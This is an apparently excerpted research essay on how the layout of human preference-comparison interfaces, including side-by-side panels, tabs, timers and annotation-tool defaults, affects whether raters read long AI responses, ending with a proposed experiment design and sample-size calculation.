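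*Llama 2* (2023) reports over a million comparisons by raters who wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. The PRISM dataset contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses it. Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues collected 1,242 comparisons for a contest in predicting human preferences (*Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, 2025).

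| Dataset | Responses on screen | Before the comparison | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Two; only a screenshot shows the arrangement | Rater writes down what the summaries seem to mean | 35 tokens on average |
| WebGPT (2021) | Two, for reading in turn; arrangement not described | Rater annotates each answer, though most steps are usually optional | 189 tokens on average |
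| InstructGPT (2022) | One per page, then all four to nine together | Rater scores each response | At most 1,000 tokens |
| Anthropic (2022) | Two at each turn of a chat; only a screenshot shows the arrangement | No separate step | 88 tokens on average (helpfulness data), 46 (harmlessness data) |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Two; arrangement not described | No separate step | 234 tokens on average |
| PRISM (2024) | Up to four in the opening turn; arrangement not described in *PRISM-X* | Rater scores each response and makes no separate choice | 50-word limit mentioned in *PRISM-X* |
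| ELOQUENT (2025) | Two, side by side with the prompt | No separate step | 250 tokens on average |

Apart from PRISM, whose row relies on the short description in *PRISM-X*, these projects' accounts of data collection omit what happened when a response was too long for its panel, whether software randomised the order, and whether the released data include each response's position.

Meta randomised the order of responses when it evaluated its finished Llama 2 models. Raters saw a Llama 2 response side by side with one from a rival model, randomly labelled A and B. In describing its training data, Meta mentions neither how the responses were arranged nor their order. The two responses in each training comparison came from different variants of Meta's own model, so a fixed order could have favoured one variant.

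When the developers give reasons for their design, they explain the steps a rater goes through or the number of responses shown. None of them explains why two responses should appear side by side rather than one above the other.

### Response length

A token is a word or part of a word, averaging roughly three quarters of a word in English. ELOQUENT's average response, the longest in the table at 250 tokens, is therefore about 190 words. A half-width column on the 40-line screen imagined earlier held 280 words, so the average response in any of these datasets would probably fit without scrolling.

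Some responses were longer than the averages. ELOQUENT took its prompts from five sources, including Vicuna. Responses to the Vicuna prompts averaged 336 tokens, with a standard deviation of 95. If their lengths are roughly normally distributed, about a third of these responses would run past the bottom of that screen.

In OpenAI's summarisation data, the long text is the original post, and the prompts containing it averaged 336 tokens, nearly ten times as many as the summaries. Raters had to remember or reread the post while judging two summaries of about 26 words each, which is a different problem from comparing two long responses.

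Some projects deliberately kept responses short. *PRISM-X* reports instructing models to stay under 50 words, partly to reduce participants' fatigue and partly to keep length from confounding the ratings. Contributors to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) wrote the assistant replies themselves, following guidelines that called for concise replies but welcomed further details related to the user's request. Such limits make responses easier to compare, but they leave little evidence in these datasets about how raters cope with 900-word responses.

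### Judging each response before comparing them

OpenAI's raters first read the two summaries without the original post and wrote "naive interpretations" of them. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. OpenAI found that the interpretations revealed ambiguities a rater might miss after reading the post, presumably because someone who knows the story fills in missing details.

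The step also made raters read both summaries, because they had to interpret each one. Interpreting a 26-word summary takes little time, but the equivalent for a 900-word response would be writing a summary of it, which could take longer than the comparison.

WebGPT's raters read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. They did the same for the second answer, then compared the two on several qualities, such as coherence, and on overall usefulness. Nakano and colleagues wanted the comparisons to be as unambiguous as possible, to reduce noise in the labels.

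Raters who followed every step would almost certainly have read both answers. But for most of the project, the interface required every step in only 10% of comparisons and let raters skip everything except the final rating in the rest. The reward model used only that final rating, and training it on some of the raters' other answers did not improve it much.

If the software chose the 10% at random, any systematic difference between the two groups' final ratings would come from the compulsory steps. The answers were about 140 words long, which is fairly long for such a dataset.

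It is hard to tell from agreement rates whether the careful procedures helped. Two WebGPT raters agreed 73% of the time, compared with 72% for OpenAI's summary raters and 72.6% for InstructGPT's. But the WebGPT answers were much longer than the summaries and probably harder to judge, and the teams treated ties differently. When one rater chose a tie and the other had a preference, the WebGPT team counted half an agreement, while the summarisation team left such cases out when it compared raters with researchers.

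Anthropic's interface had no separate reading step, and its researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time, compared with 74% for OpenAI's WebGPT and about 73% for its summaries. The interface is only one possible cause of the lower agreement. Anthropic selected its raters mainly by how well they wrote and gave them little instruction on what counts as helpful, whereas OpenAI trained its raters and monitored their agreement in both projects.

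The WebGPT team used a simpler form to compare the model's answers with popular ones from Reddit. The team wanted a more realistic test of what people prefer, so raters got minimal instructions and judged only accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. When only one answer appeared on the form, raters gave it an absolute rating from "very bad" to "very good".

The InstructGPT screenshots show the two-stage layout. On the scoring page, the prompt is on the left and a single response is on the right, above the questions about it. The ranking page has columns from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)", and each response is in a small card with about five words per line. A response of the maximum length, roughly 750 words, would fill about 150 lines at that width, or nearly four screens of 40 lines.

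So the rater does most of the reading at a comfortable width but compares the responses in uncomfortably narrow columns. The first-stage scores may reduce this problem, because a rater who gave one response a 6 and another a 3 can rank them without rereading. If the scores were close, the rater would have to reread the responses in the narrow columns or rely on memory.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives speed as the reason for showing so many responses. A rater who reads two responses produces one comparison, or half a comparison per response. Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons, or four per response, which is eight times as many for the same amount of reading. Ranking four produces three times as many per response as comparing two.

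These comparisons are less informative than the same number of independent ones because each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together for training, the reward model overfitted, learning the examples too closely to predict new ones well. The team solved this by training on all the pairs from each prompt together.

ELOQUENT's organisers, by contrast, had responses from several models to each prompt but showed raters only two at a time. Butenko, who led the annotation work, writes in *Modeling human preference* that judging one pair at a time was far more manageable than judging all the models at once. Some of the responses were long, so the team may have had little alternative.

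### Choosing a reply in a chat

In Anthropic's interface, the reply a rater picks becomes part of the conversation, and the rater writes the next message in response to it. This gives the rater a good reason to read the chosen reply carefully. The rater can skim the rejected reply without consequence because the conversation continues without it.

Editing may widen this gap, because raters have to read a response closely to improve it but don't have to look at the other one again. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an annotation process similar to Llama 2's, with an added step that encouraged raters to improve the response they had preferred. Anthropic had earlier let some raters edit one of the two replies, although this affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

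Anthropic's team also had to deal with models that answered at different speeds. One of its methods generated several replies, most often 16, and showed only the one that a reward model scored highest. The interface could display an ordinary model's reply as it was being written, but not a reply chosen this way. When the team compared the two kinds of model, it held back both replies until both were complete, "to mitigate bias". Copilot Arena later adopted the same precaution.

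Anthropic and Meta both asked raters how strongly they preferred a response, but used the answers differently. Anthropic's raters chose from a row of buttons, with a small A and a small B near the middle for replies that seemed equally good or bad. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest alike.

Meta's raters had to choose a response and then call it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta kept even the last group and used the strength of the preference in training, by adding a margin, m, to the usual penalty:

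Penalty = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin m is larger for a stronger preference. If the chosen response leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 when m is 0, as in the ordinary formula, and 0.69 when m is 1. The higher penalty makes training push the scores further apart.

If a rater has not read both responses and admits to being unsure, Anthropic's data omits the comparison, but Meta's still records one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Labels from unsure raters seem to be of limited use. Meta's helpfulness model predicted the rater's choice in 80.7% of test pairs where one response was rated "significantly better", but in only 54.7% where it was "negligibly better" or the rater was unsure. Most pairs in the second group may simply have been close in quality.

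PRISM's participants rated each response separately on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The scale hid the underlying number, from 1 to 100, so that people would not anchor on particular values. Participants had up to four responses to rate, so they could still adjust one rating in light of another if the interface kept the earlier ones visible.

### How long a comparison takes

Two of the teams report how long a comparison took. WebGPT's averaged about 10 minutes, while Butenko gives an average of 10 to 15 minutes for ELOQUENT.

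Reading each text once accounts for less than half of that time. At 200 words a minute, two average WebGPT answers take less than a minute and a half to read, and two average ELOQUENT responses take just under two minutes. WebGPT raters could also examine references and annotate claims. ELOQUENT raters judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately, checked facts, and explained each judgement, usually in two or three sentences.

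Butenko also reports that some responses took several minutes to read. At 200 words a minute, a three-minute response has 600 words, or about 800 tokens, which is nearly four standard deviations above ELOQUENT's average. Either very few responses were that long, or people read more slowly than 200 words a minute when judging responses. If they read more slowly, the nine minutes estimated earlier for two 900-word responses is too short.

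Butenko reports that raters often went back to the text while applying the criteria, which fits the rereading recorded in PreferRead. Five criteria probably prompt more rereading than a single question about which response is better, because a rater who has just judged safety may need to look again to judge truthfulness. Having both responses on screen should make it easier to go back to them.

Mikhailov and colleagues write that the prompt and both responses appeared side by side. This could mean that the prompt had its own column, leaving each response about a third of the width. A separate column would have been useful for ELOQUENT's news summarisation prompts, which averaged 187 tokens, twice the length of the responses. Much of the column would have been empty for the short questions that made up most of the dataset.

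Butenko's team told raters to skip any task that would take more than 30 minutes. This rule probably removes the longest and most difficult pairs first, so it can make comparisons of long responses look easier than they are. The team also limited each rater to 30 tasks a day so that the most productive raters would not dominate the data. At the average speed, 30 tasks would take 5 to 7.5 hours.

Pay influences how long raters are willing to spend. ELOQUENT's raters earned an average of $15 an hour, or $2.50 to $3.75 per comparison. WebGPT and the summarisation project also paid by the hour. Anthropic recruited raters from two platforms. Those on Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data, earned a fixed amount per task, which the team acknowledges encouraged quicker conversations.

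At ten minutes each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have taken about 236,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person. Projects of that size can spend only a fraction of that time on each comparison, whatever the layout. Meta says it chose a simple comparison of two responses mainly to collect the widest possible variety of prompts. A longer procedure would have produced fewer prompts for the same money.

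### Defaults in annotation tools

The summarisation team built its own website to customise the interface and keep it the same for every rater. Many smaller teams use an existing annotation tool and may never change its layout. Potato's pairwise mode, Label Studio's comparison template and Labelbox's preference editor all show the responses side by side.

| | Potato | Label Studio template | Labelbox editor |
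|---|---|---|---|
| How the rater chooses | Clicks on a response, or moves a slider in another mode | Clicks on a response | Assigns a classification to a response |
| Names of the responses | "A" and "B", unless the team changes or hides them | None in the template | Not described |
| Option for a tie | Only if the team adds it | None in the template | Depends on the categories the team defines |
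| Long responses | Not described | Boxes grow with the text | Not described |

In Potato's default mode and in the Label Studio template, raters vote by clicking the response itself. They can do this as soon as the openings are visible, without scrolling to the end. Potato also has keyboard shortcuts, 1 for the first response and 2 for the second, so raters can vote without clicking the text. The two keys are equally easy to press, unlike Copilot Arena's shortcuts.

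Without a tie option, a rater who can't decide has to pick one response. Potato's slider mode avoids this because the slider starts in the middle, at "Equal". But a rater in a hurry might also leave it there, so many neutral ratings could mean either that the responses were similar or that raters didn't read them closely.

The Label Studio template shows its two boxes side by side only when the area holding them is at least 1,000 pixels wide, because the boxes leave just 2% of the width for a 20-pixel gap. The area must be wider still if padding adds to the width of each box. In a narrower area the boxes stack, which could easily happen on a laptop with other panels open.

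The problem is worse on a phone, where web pages are typically about 400 pixels wide. The template has no rule that widens a box once it has dropped below the other. Unless other style rules in the tool override this, each response would stay in a column half as wide as the screen, with perhaps two or three words to a line and empty space beside it. The rater would have both the long scroll of a stacked page and the narrow lines of a side-by-side one. A team that expects raters to use phones would have to change the template so that each box fills the width.

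Labelbox lets raters switch between formatted and plain text. Headings, bold type and lists make a long response easier to scan, but in plain text the rater sees the symbols that produce them, such as asterisks. Two raters could therefore judge the same pair after seeing it displayed quite differently, and plain text would put a heavily formatted response at a greater disadvantage.

A team can also import predicted classifications into Labelbox, so that raters correct existing labels. This saves time, but it may encourage raters to accept a prediction without reading both responses. Few raters in Wu's choice-blindness experiment objected to a wrongly recorded choice, but they believed it was their own. People may be more critical of a model's prediction.

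None of the three guides mentions shuffling the responses. In Label Studio, the imported file labels them "answer1" and "answer2", and the template puts "answer1" in the first box. Potato similarly reads the responses from a list. If a team always lists the new model's response first and does not shuffle, that response will be on the left in every comparison.

Potato saves each choice as "A" or "B", or as a number that is negative when the rater prefers the left response, so the raw file records the winner's position. A team that shuffles the responses before importing them also has to save which model was A in each pair.

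Teams often drop the position of each response when they prepare the data for training. Meta, for example, converted each comparison into a chosen and a rejected response, which is all the reward model needs. If a team publishes only that version, other researchers cannot check the labels for position bias, even if the interface recorded the positions.

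## How can a team get both responses read, and test its layout?

Randomizing the order of the responses balances position effects between models, but it doesn't get raters to read text they would otherwise skip. Other safeguards are meant to do that, but raters can get around most of them, and there is little evidence on how well they work.

### Random order and swapped repeats

Randomising the order of responses takes almost no effort. The software should choose the order afresh each time it shows a pair, because if every rater sees the same order, the team can't separate a response's quality from its position for that pair. Even with random ordering, a small dataset can end up unbalanced. In 100 comparisons between two models, there is a 13% chance that one of them comes first at least 58 times. Showing each pair equally often in both orders avoids this.

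Repeating some pairs with the responses swapped, as *PARIKSHA* did, can reveal raters who favour a position, but people also change their minds. If raters switch to the other response in 15% of swapped repeats and 10% of repeats in the original order, position accounts for only about five of the 15 percentage points.

Showing a rater the same pair again uses a lot of their time when each pair takes about nine minutes to read. It can also make raters look more careful than they are, because a rater who recognises the pair may give the same verdict without rereading it.

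### Scroll requirements and timers

A scroll requirement keeps the voting buttons disabled until the last line of each response has appeared on screen. In a tabbed display, this also makes raters open both tabs.

People often skip text when an interface lets them. *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* covers 7,378 people in seven studies and estimates that only 6% to 8.9% could plausibly have read the form. Raters have more reason to read because it is their job, but they can still easily miss hidden text. One trial in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) compared a shop's terms behind a link with the same terms in a scrollable box. People who saw the box answered 26.3% more questions correctly. A response behind an unopened tab is much like the terms behind the link, so making raters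 open the tab seems worthwhile.

Requiring raters to scroll doesn't ensure that they read the responses. A rater can press the End key and reach the bottom in a second. Someone using a screen reader may listen to the whole text without scrolling and find the buttons still disabled.

Penn State's *Layout change can make licensing agreements more agreeable* describes an experiment in which 52 participants saw an ordinary software licence, one they had to scroll through before accepting, or a simplified one spread over several pages. The simplified licence improved understanding, but the researchers attributed this to people's better attitude towards it, not to the extra time they spent on it. The article gives no separate comprehension result for forced scrolling.

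A timer makes rushing harder only if it is long enough. Chang and colleagues, who recorded raters' gaze and cursor movements, asked them to spend at least 90 seconds in the conversation step. At 200 words a minute, a rater could read 300 words in that time, a sixth of the total for two 900-word responses. Reading both in full would take nine minutes, but a timer that long would delay faster readers, and others could wait for it to run out without reading.

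Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested shorter timers on 293 parents. The parents read a privacy policy for a children's learning site, then took a six-question quiz without going back to the text. Some versions of the policy appeared on one page, and others on six pages that each stayed up for at least five seconds. The table shows how many parents got at least five questions right on their first attempt:

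| Version of the policy | One page | Six timed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 30.6% |
| Key terms highlighted and explained | 20.8% | 14.5% |

The timed pages seem to have helped with one version and hurt with the other. But each group had only about 50 parents, and neither difference was reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. *Using Multiple, Shorter Pages Does Not Improve Poor Consent Form Reading Rates* (Biery and Knepp, 2022) also found no benefit from dividing a text into pages.

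Teams can't rely on raters to report whether they read everything. Ma and colleagues asked parents whether they had fully read the policy and whether they understood it, and about 85% of the answers were positive. But only 41.7% of parents in the most successful group passed the quiz on their first try.

### Questions about the later part of each response

A question about the end of a response tests reading more directly. If two answers about a cancelled flight explain only in their last paragraphs what to do when the airline rejects a claim, the team might ask raters what each answer advises. With four options per question, a rater who guesses has a 25% chance of getting any one question right and about a 6% chance of getting both right. The main drawback is the time it takes to write the questions and for raters to answer them.

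If the question comes before the verdict, the rater may search for the answer and ignore the rest. Raters will also soon learn to expect questions about the ending. In another Behavioural Insights Team trial, a summary table of a phone company's key terms reduced correct answers about the other terms by 6.9%. A reading question could similarly draw attention away from other passages and give the one it asks about too much weight in the verdict.

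A question asked after the verdict can't change it, for better or worse, unless the rater goes back and judges the pair again. Ma and colleagues sent some parents who failed the quiz back to the policy, and 64.9% of those who retook the quiz improved their score. But the second quiz had the same questions, so some parents may have looked only for the answers they had missed.

General attention checks are a poor substitute. Oppenheimer (2009) introduced a check that identifies participants who don't follow instructions, but a rater can follow instructions and still skip the end of a response. YouGov found that pass rates depend on where a check appears and whether it contains a line break, and that attention rises and falls during a survey. So if a rater fails one check, it makes more sense to collect a new verdict on that pair than to discard all of the rater's work.

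Checks might also change how people answer. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, found no evidence of this in two studies with 816 people in total. But their participants were filling in a management questionnaire, and a question about a response's last paragraph is more likely to affect how people judge that response.

### Separate ratings, synchronised scrolling and logs

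If the interface asks raters to rate each response before showing the two together, as the InstructGPT interface does, they have to open both. The ratings also help catch mistakes. If a rater gives A a 6 and B a 3 but then chooses B, the software can ask whether they clicked the wrong button. But raters can score a response after reading only its first paragraph, and may then stick to that score to seem consistent. Rating each response first also takes time, and may lead raters to overlook omissions they would have noticed in a direct comparison.

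Synchronised scrolling moves both panels of a side-by-side display together, which can halve the scrolling when each response has its own box. It works best if the responses cover the same points in the same order. If one response has 1,200 words and the other 600, the software must either let the shorter one end halfway through the longer one or scroll the longer one twice as fast. Raters therefore need a way to turn synchronisation off. There seems to be no published test of whether synchronised scrolling helps people compare AI responses.

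A team can use logs of scroll depth and tab switches to identify text that raters can't have read, though logging doesn't make raters read more. For example, if the last 300 words were on screen for six seconds, a rater would have had to read 3,000 words a minute to finish them. The logs can't confirm that a rater did read something, because text can stay on screen while the rater is away.

Deleting every label from a rater who stopped early would be a mistake. Someone who finds dangerous advice in the first paragraph has good reason to stop reading, and the verdict may be one of the clearest in the dataset. Logging also carries a privacy risk. *Tracing How Annotators Think* warns that mouse-tracking data may reveal participants' identities. A record of which lines were visible probably reveals less than a full record of cursor movements.

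### Replacing long text with linked claims

A team can also change the content that raters see. In Shi, Cheng and colleagues' *DxHF* (2025), raters can click a button that moves the two responses to the sides of the screen and lists short claims from each in the middle. A language model splits each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information, mostly in the original words. The interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses.

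Shi and colleagues asked 160 people to compare five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface. People's choices matched the existing labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% of the time without it (p = 0.029). Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Over 100 comparisons, DxHF would produce about five more matching labels and take an extra half hour.

The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who were completely certain of their answers. But people rated their certainty after using the interface, so the interface could have affected their ratings.

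The labels came from Anthropic's dataset, where researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time, so matching a label is weak evidence of better judgement. The study also used only ten pairs. Shi and colleagues excluded responses of fewer than five sentences but did not specifically select very long ones, so the effect on 900-word responses is unknown.

Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. They acknowledge that the language model could introduce bias. One participant warned that users might not read the text as a whole. If the software wrongly shows an important warning in pale grey, a rater may be more likely to miss it than in the original response.

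### Designing the missing experiment

To measure how layout affects comparisons of long responses, a team needs to show the same pairs in different layouts and keep everything else as similar as possible. It could start with prompts that require no expert knowledge and prepare two responses to each, similar in quality but different in wording. Responses would be about 150 words long in some pairs, 450 in others and 900 in the rest.

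The team would then plant errors in some of the responses. For example, a user might ask for a week of dinners for a child with a nut allergy. Near the end of one response, a recipe calls for almonds, while a recipe at the same point in the other calls for sunflower seeds. Anyone who notices the almonds should prefer the other response. The team can check this by showing a few people just the prompt and the two passages.

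*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of matched insertion to test reward models on responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o was worse at detecting errors in the middle of a response, while another model was best at detecting those near the end. People may show a different pattern. A test with people also needs pairs with different wording, because an error is unusually easy to spot side by side when the two responses are otherwise identical.

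Researchers have planted content to test human readers too. Sovern describes an experiment in which 543 students could join a social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. An error planted in an AI response should be less outlandish, since someone who is only skimming might notice an absurd one.

Each pair chosen for planted errors needs five versions. One has no error, and the other four each have one error, placed early or late in either the first or the second response. "First" means the left panel in a side-by-side display, the response shown first in a one-at-a-time display, and the default tab in a tabbed display. The software randomises which response comes first.

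The software also randomly assigns each rater to one layout for the whole session, so that experience with one layout doesn't affect ratings in the other. In two of its trials, the Behavioural Insights Team found that a design's effect depended on whether people had already done another experiment, so it analysed only the results from people who had not. Raters should also practise before the test begins, because unfamiliarity may have lowered agreement in the new interface that Gooding and colleagues tested.

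In every layout, raters answer the same question, "Which response is better?", and see completed responses in a window of the same size. The team should leave out scroll requirements and other safeguards because they could hide differences between the layouts. As part of the one-at-a-time layout, raters can't return to the first response, and they can't vote until the second has appeared.

Each rater judges seven ordinary pairs and then a final pair, which contains a planted error for four raters in five. After the last verdict, the responses disappear and the rater answers a surprise question about what, if anything, either response suggested that was unsuitable for the child. Each rater gets this question only once because they would look for errors after seeing it. The raters whose final pair had no error show how often people report one that isn't there.

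In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), annotators highlighted and explained errors in two answers, which is a more precise way to record whether raters notice them. But raters who know they have to look for errors will probably read more carefully than usual.

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of raters who identify the planted error |
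| Coverage | Gaze or cursor records for each response, possibly from only some raters |
| Position share | How often the first response wins in the ordinary pairs |
| Time | Median time per comparison, including the verdict |

If raters miss late errors more often than early ones, a likely reason is that they didn't read that far. The team can use the coverage records to help confirm this, and to separate errors a rater never reached from errors the rater read but did not recognise or remember. Raters may forget more often in the one-at-a-time display, because the first response has been off the screen for some time when the surprise question appears.

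### How many comparisons are needed?

The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of independent comparisons needed in each layout:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two layouts, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size d.

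When the first response wins about half of the comparisons, p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for each layout. For a difference of 3 percentage points, n is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,360 comparisons in each layout. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

Comparisons by the same rater aren't fully independent, because a rater who favours the left panel will tend to do so repeatedly. To allow for this, the team multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's position choices. A ρ of 0.05 is only a guess, which a pilot study could replace:

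| Ordinary pairs per rater | Comparisons per layout | Raters per layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,360 | 4,360 |
| 7 | 5,670 | 810 |
| 50 | 15,040 | 301 |

If each rater judges seven ordinary pairs, three layouts would require about 2,430 raters. If a comparison takes six minutes on average, each rater would spend 48 minutes on the eight pairs. At $15 an hour, pay would total about $29,000, not including practice. Testing all three differences between layouts with a strict correction for multiple comparisons would raise the basic figure from 4,360 to about 5,820.

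### Why plant errors instead of measuring agreement?

Suppose 10% of raters skip the second response in one layout and 20% skip it in another. As in the earlier example, the better response leads by one point on the reward scale, and those who skip the second response choose at random. Suppose also that raters who read the second response catch 70% of its errors.

| Result | 10% don't read the second response | 20% don't read it |
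|---|---|---|
| First response wins | 50% | 50% |
| Two raters agree | 58.6% | 56.8% |
| Raters detect an error in the second response | 63% | 56% |

The position share is the same in both layouts, so it would not reveal the problem however many comparisons the team collected. Agreement falls by less than two points, and detecting that drop would take about 11,600 pairs per layout, each judged by two people. Finding the seven-point drop in detection would take only about 770 comparisons per layout.

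Those 770 comparisons would all need an error in the second response. The full experiment splits each layout's 810 raters among five versions of the final pair, which gives 162 per version. That is enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in how often raters find late errors in the second response, but not a difference of seven points. A team that mainly wants to know whether raters read the end of the second response could plant most of its errors there.

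Agreement is also harder to interpret, because it can rise when raters take the same shortcut. When the team plants an error, it knows where the error is and which response a careful reader should choose.

The planted errors won't show how much missed reading matters in everyday comparisons, where the last paragraph may rarely change which response people prefer. The ordinary pairs can help show this because the same pairs appear in all three layouts. If longer responses win more often in one layout, for example, the layout is probably affecting the preference labels as well as how much people read.
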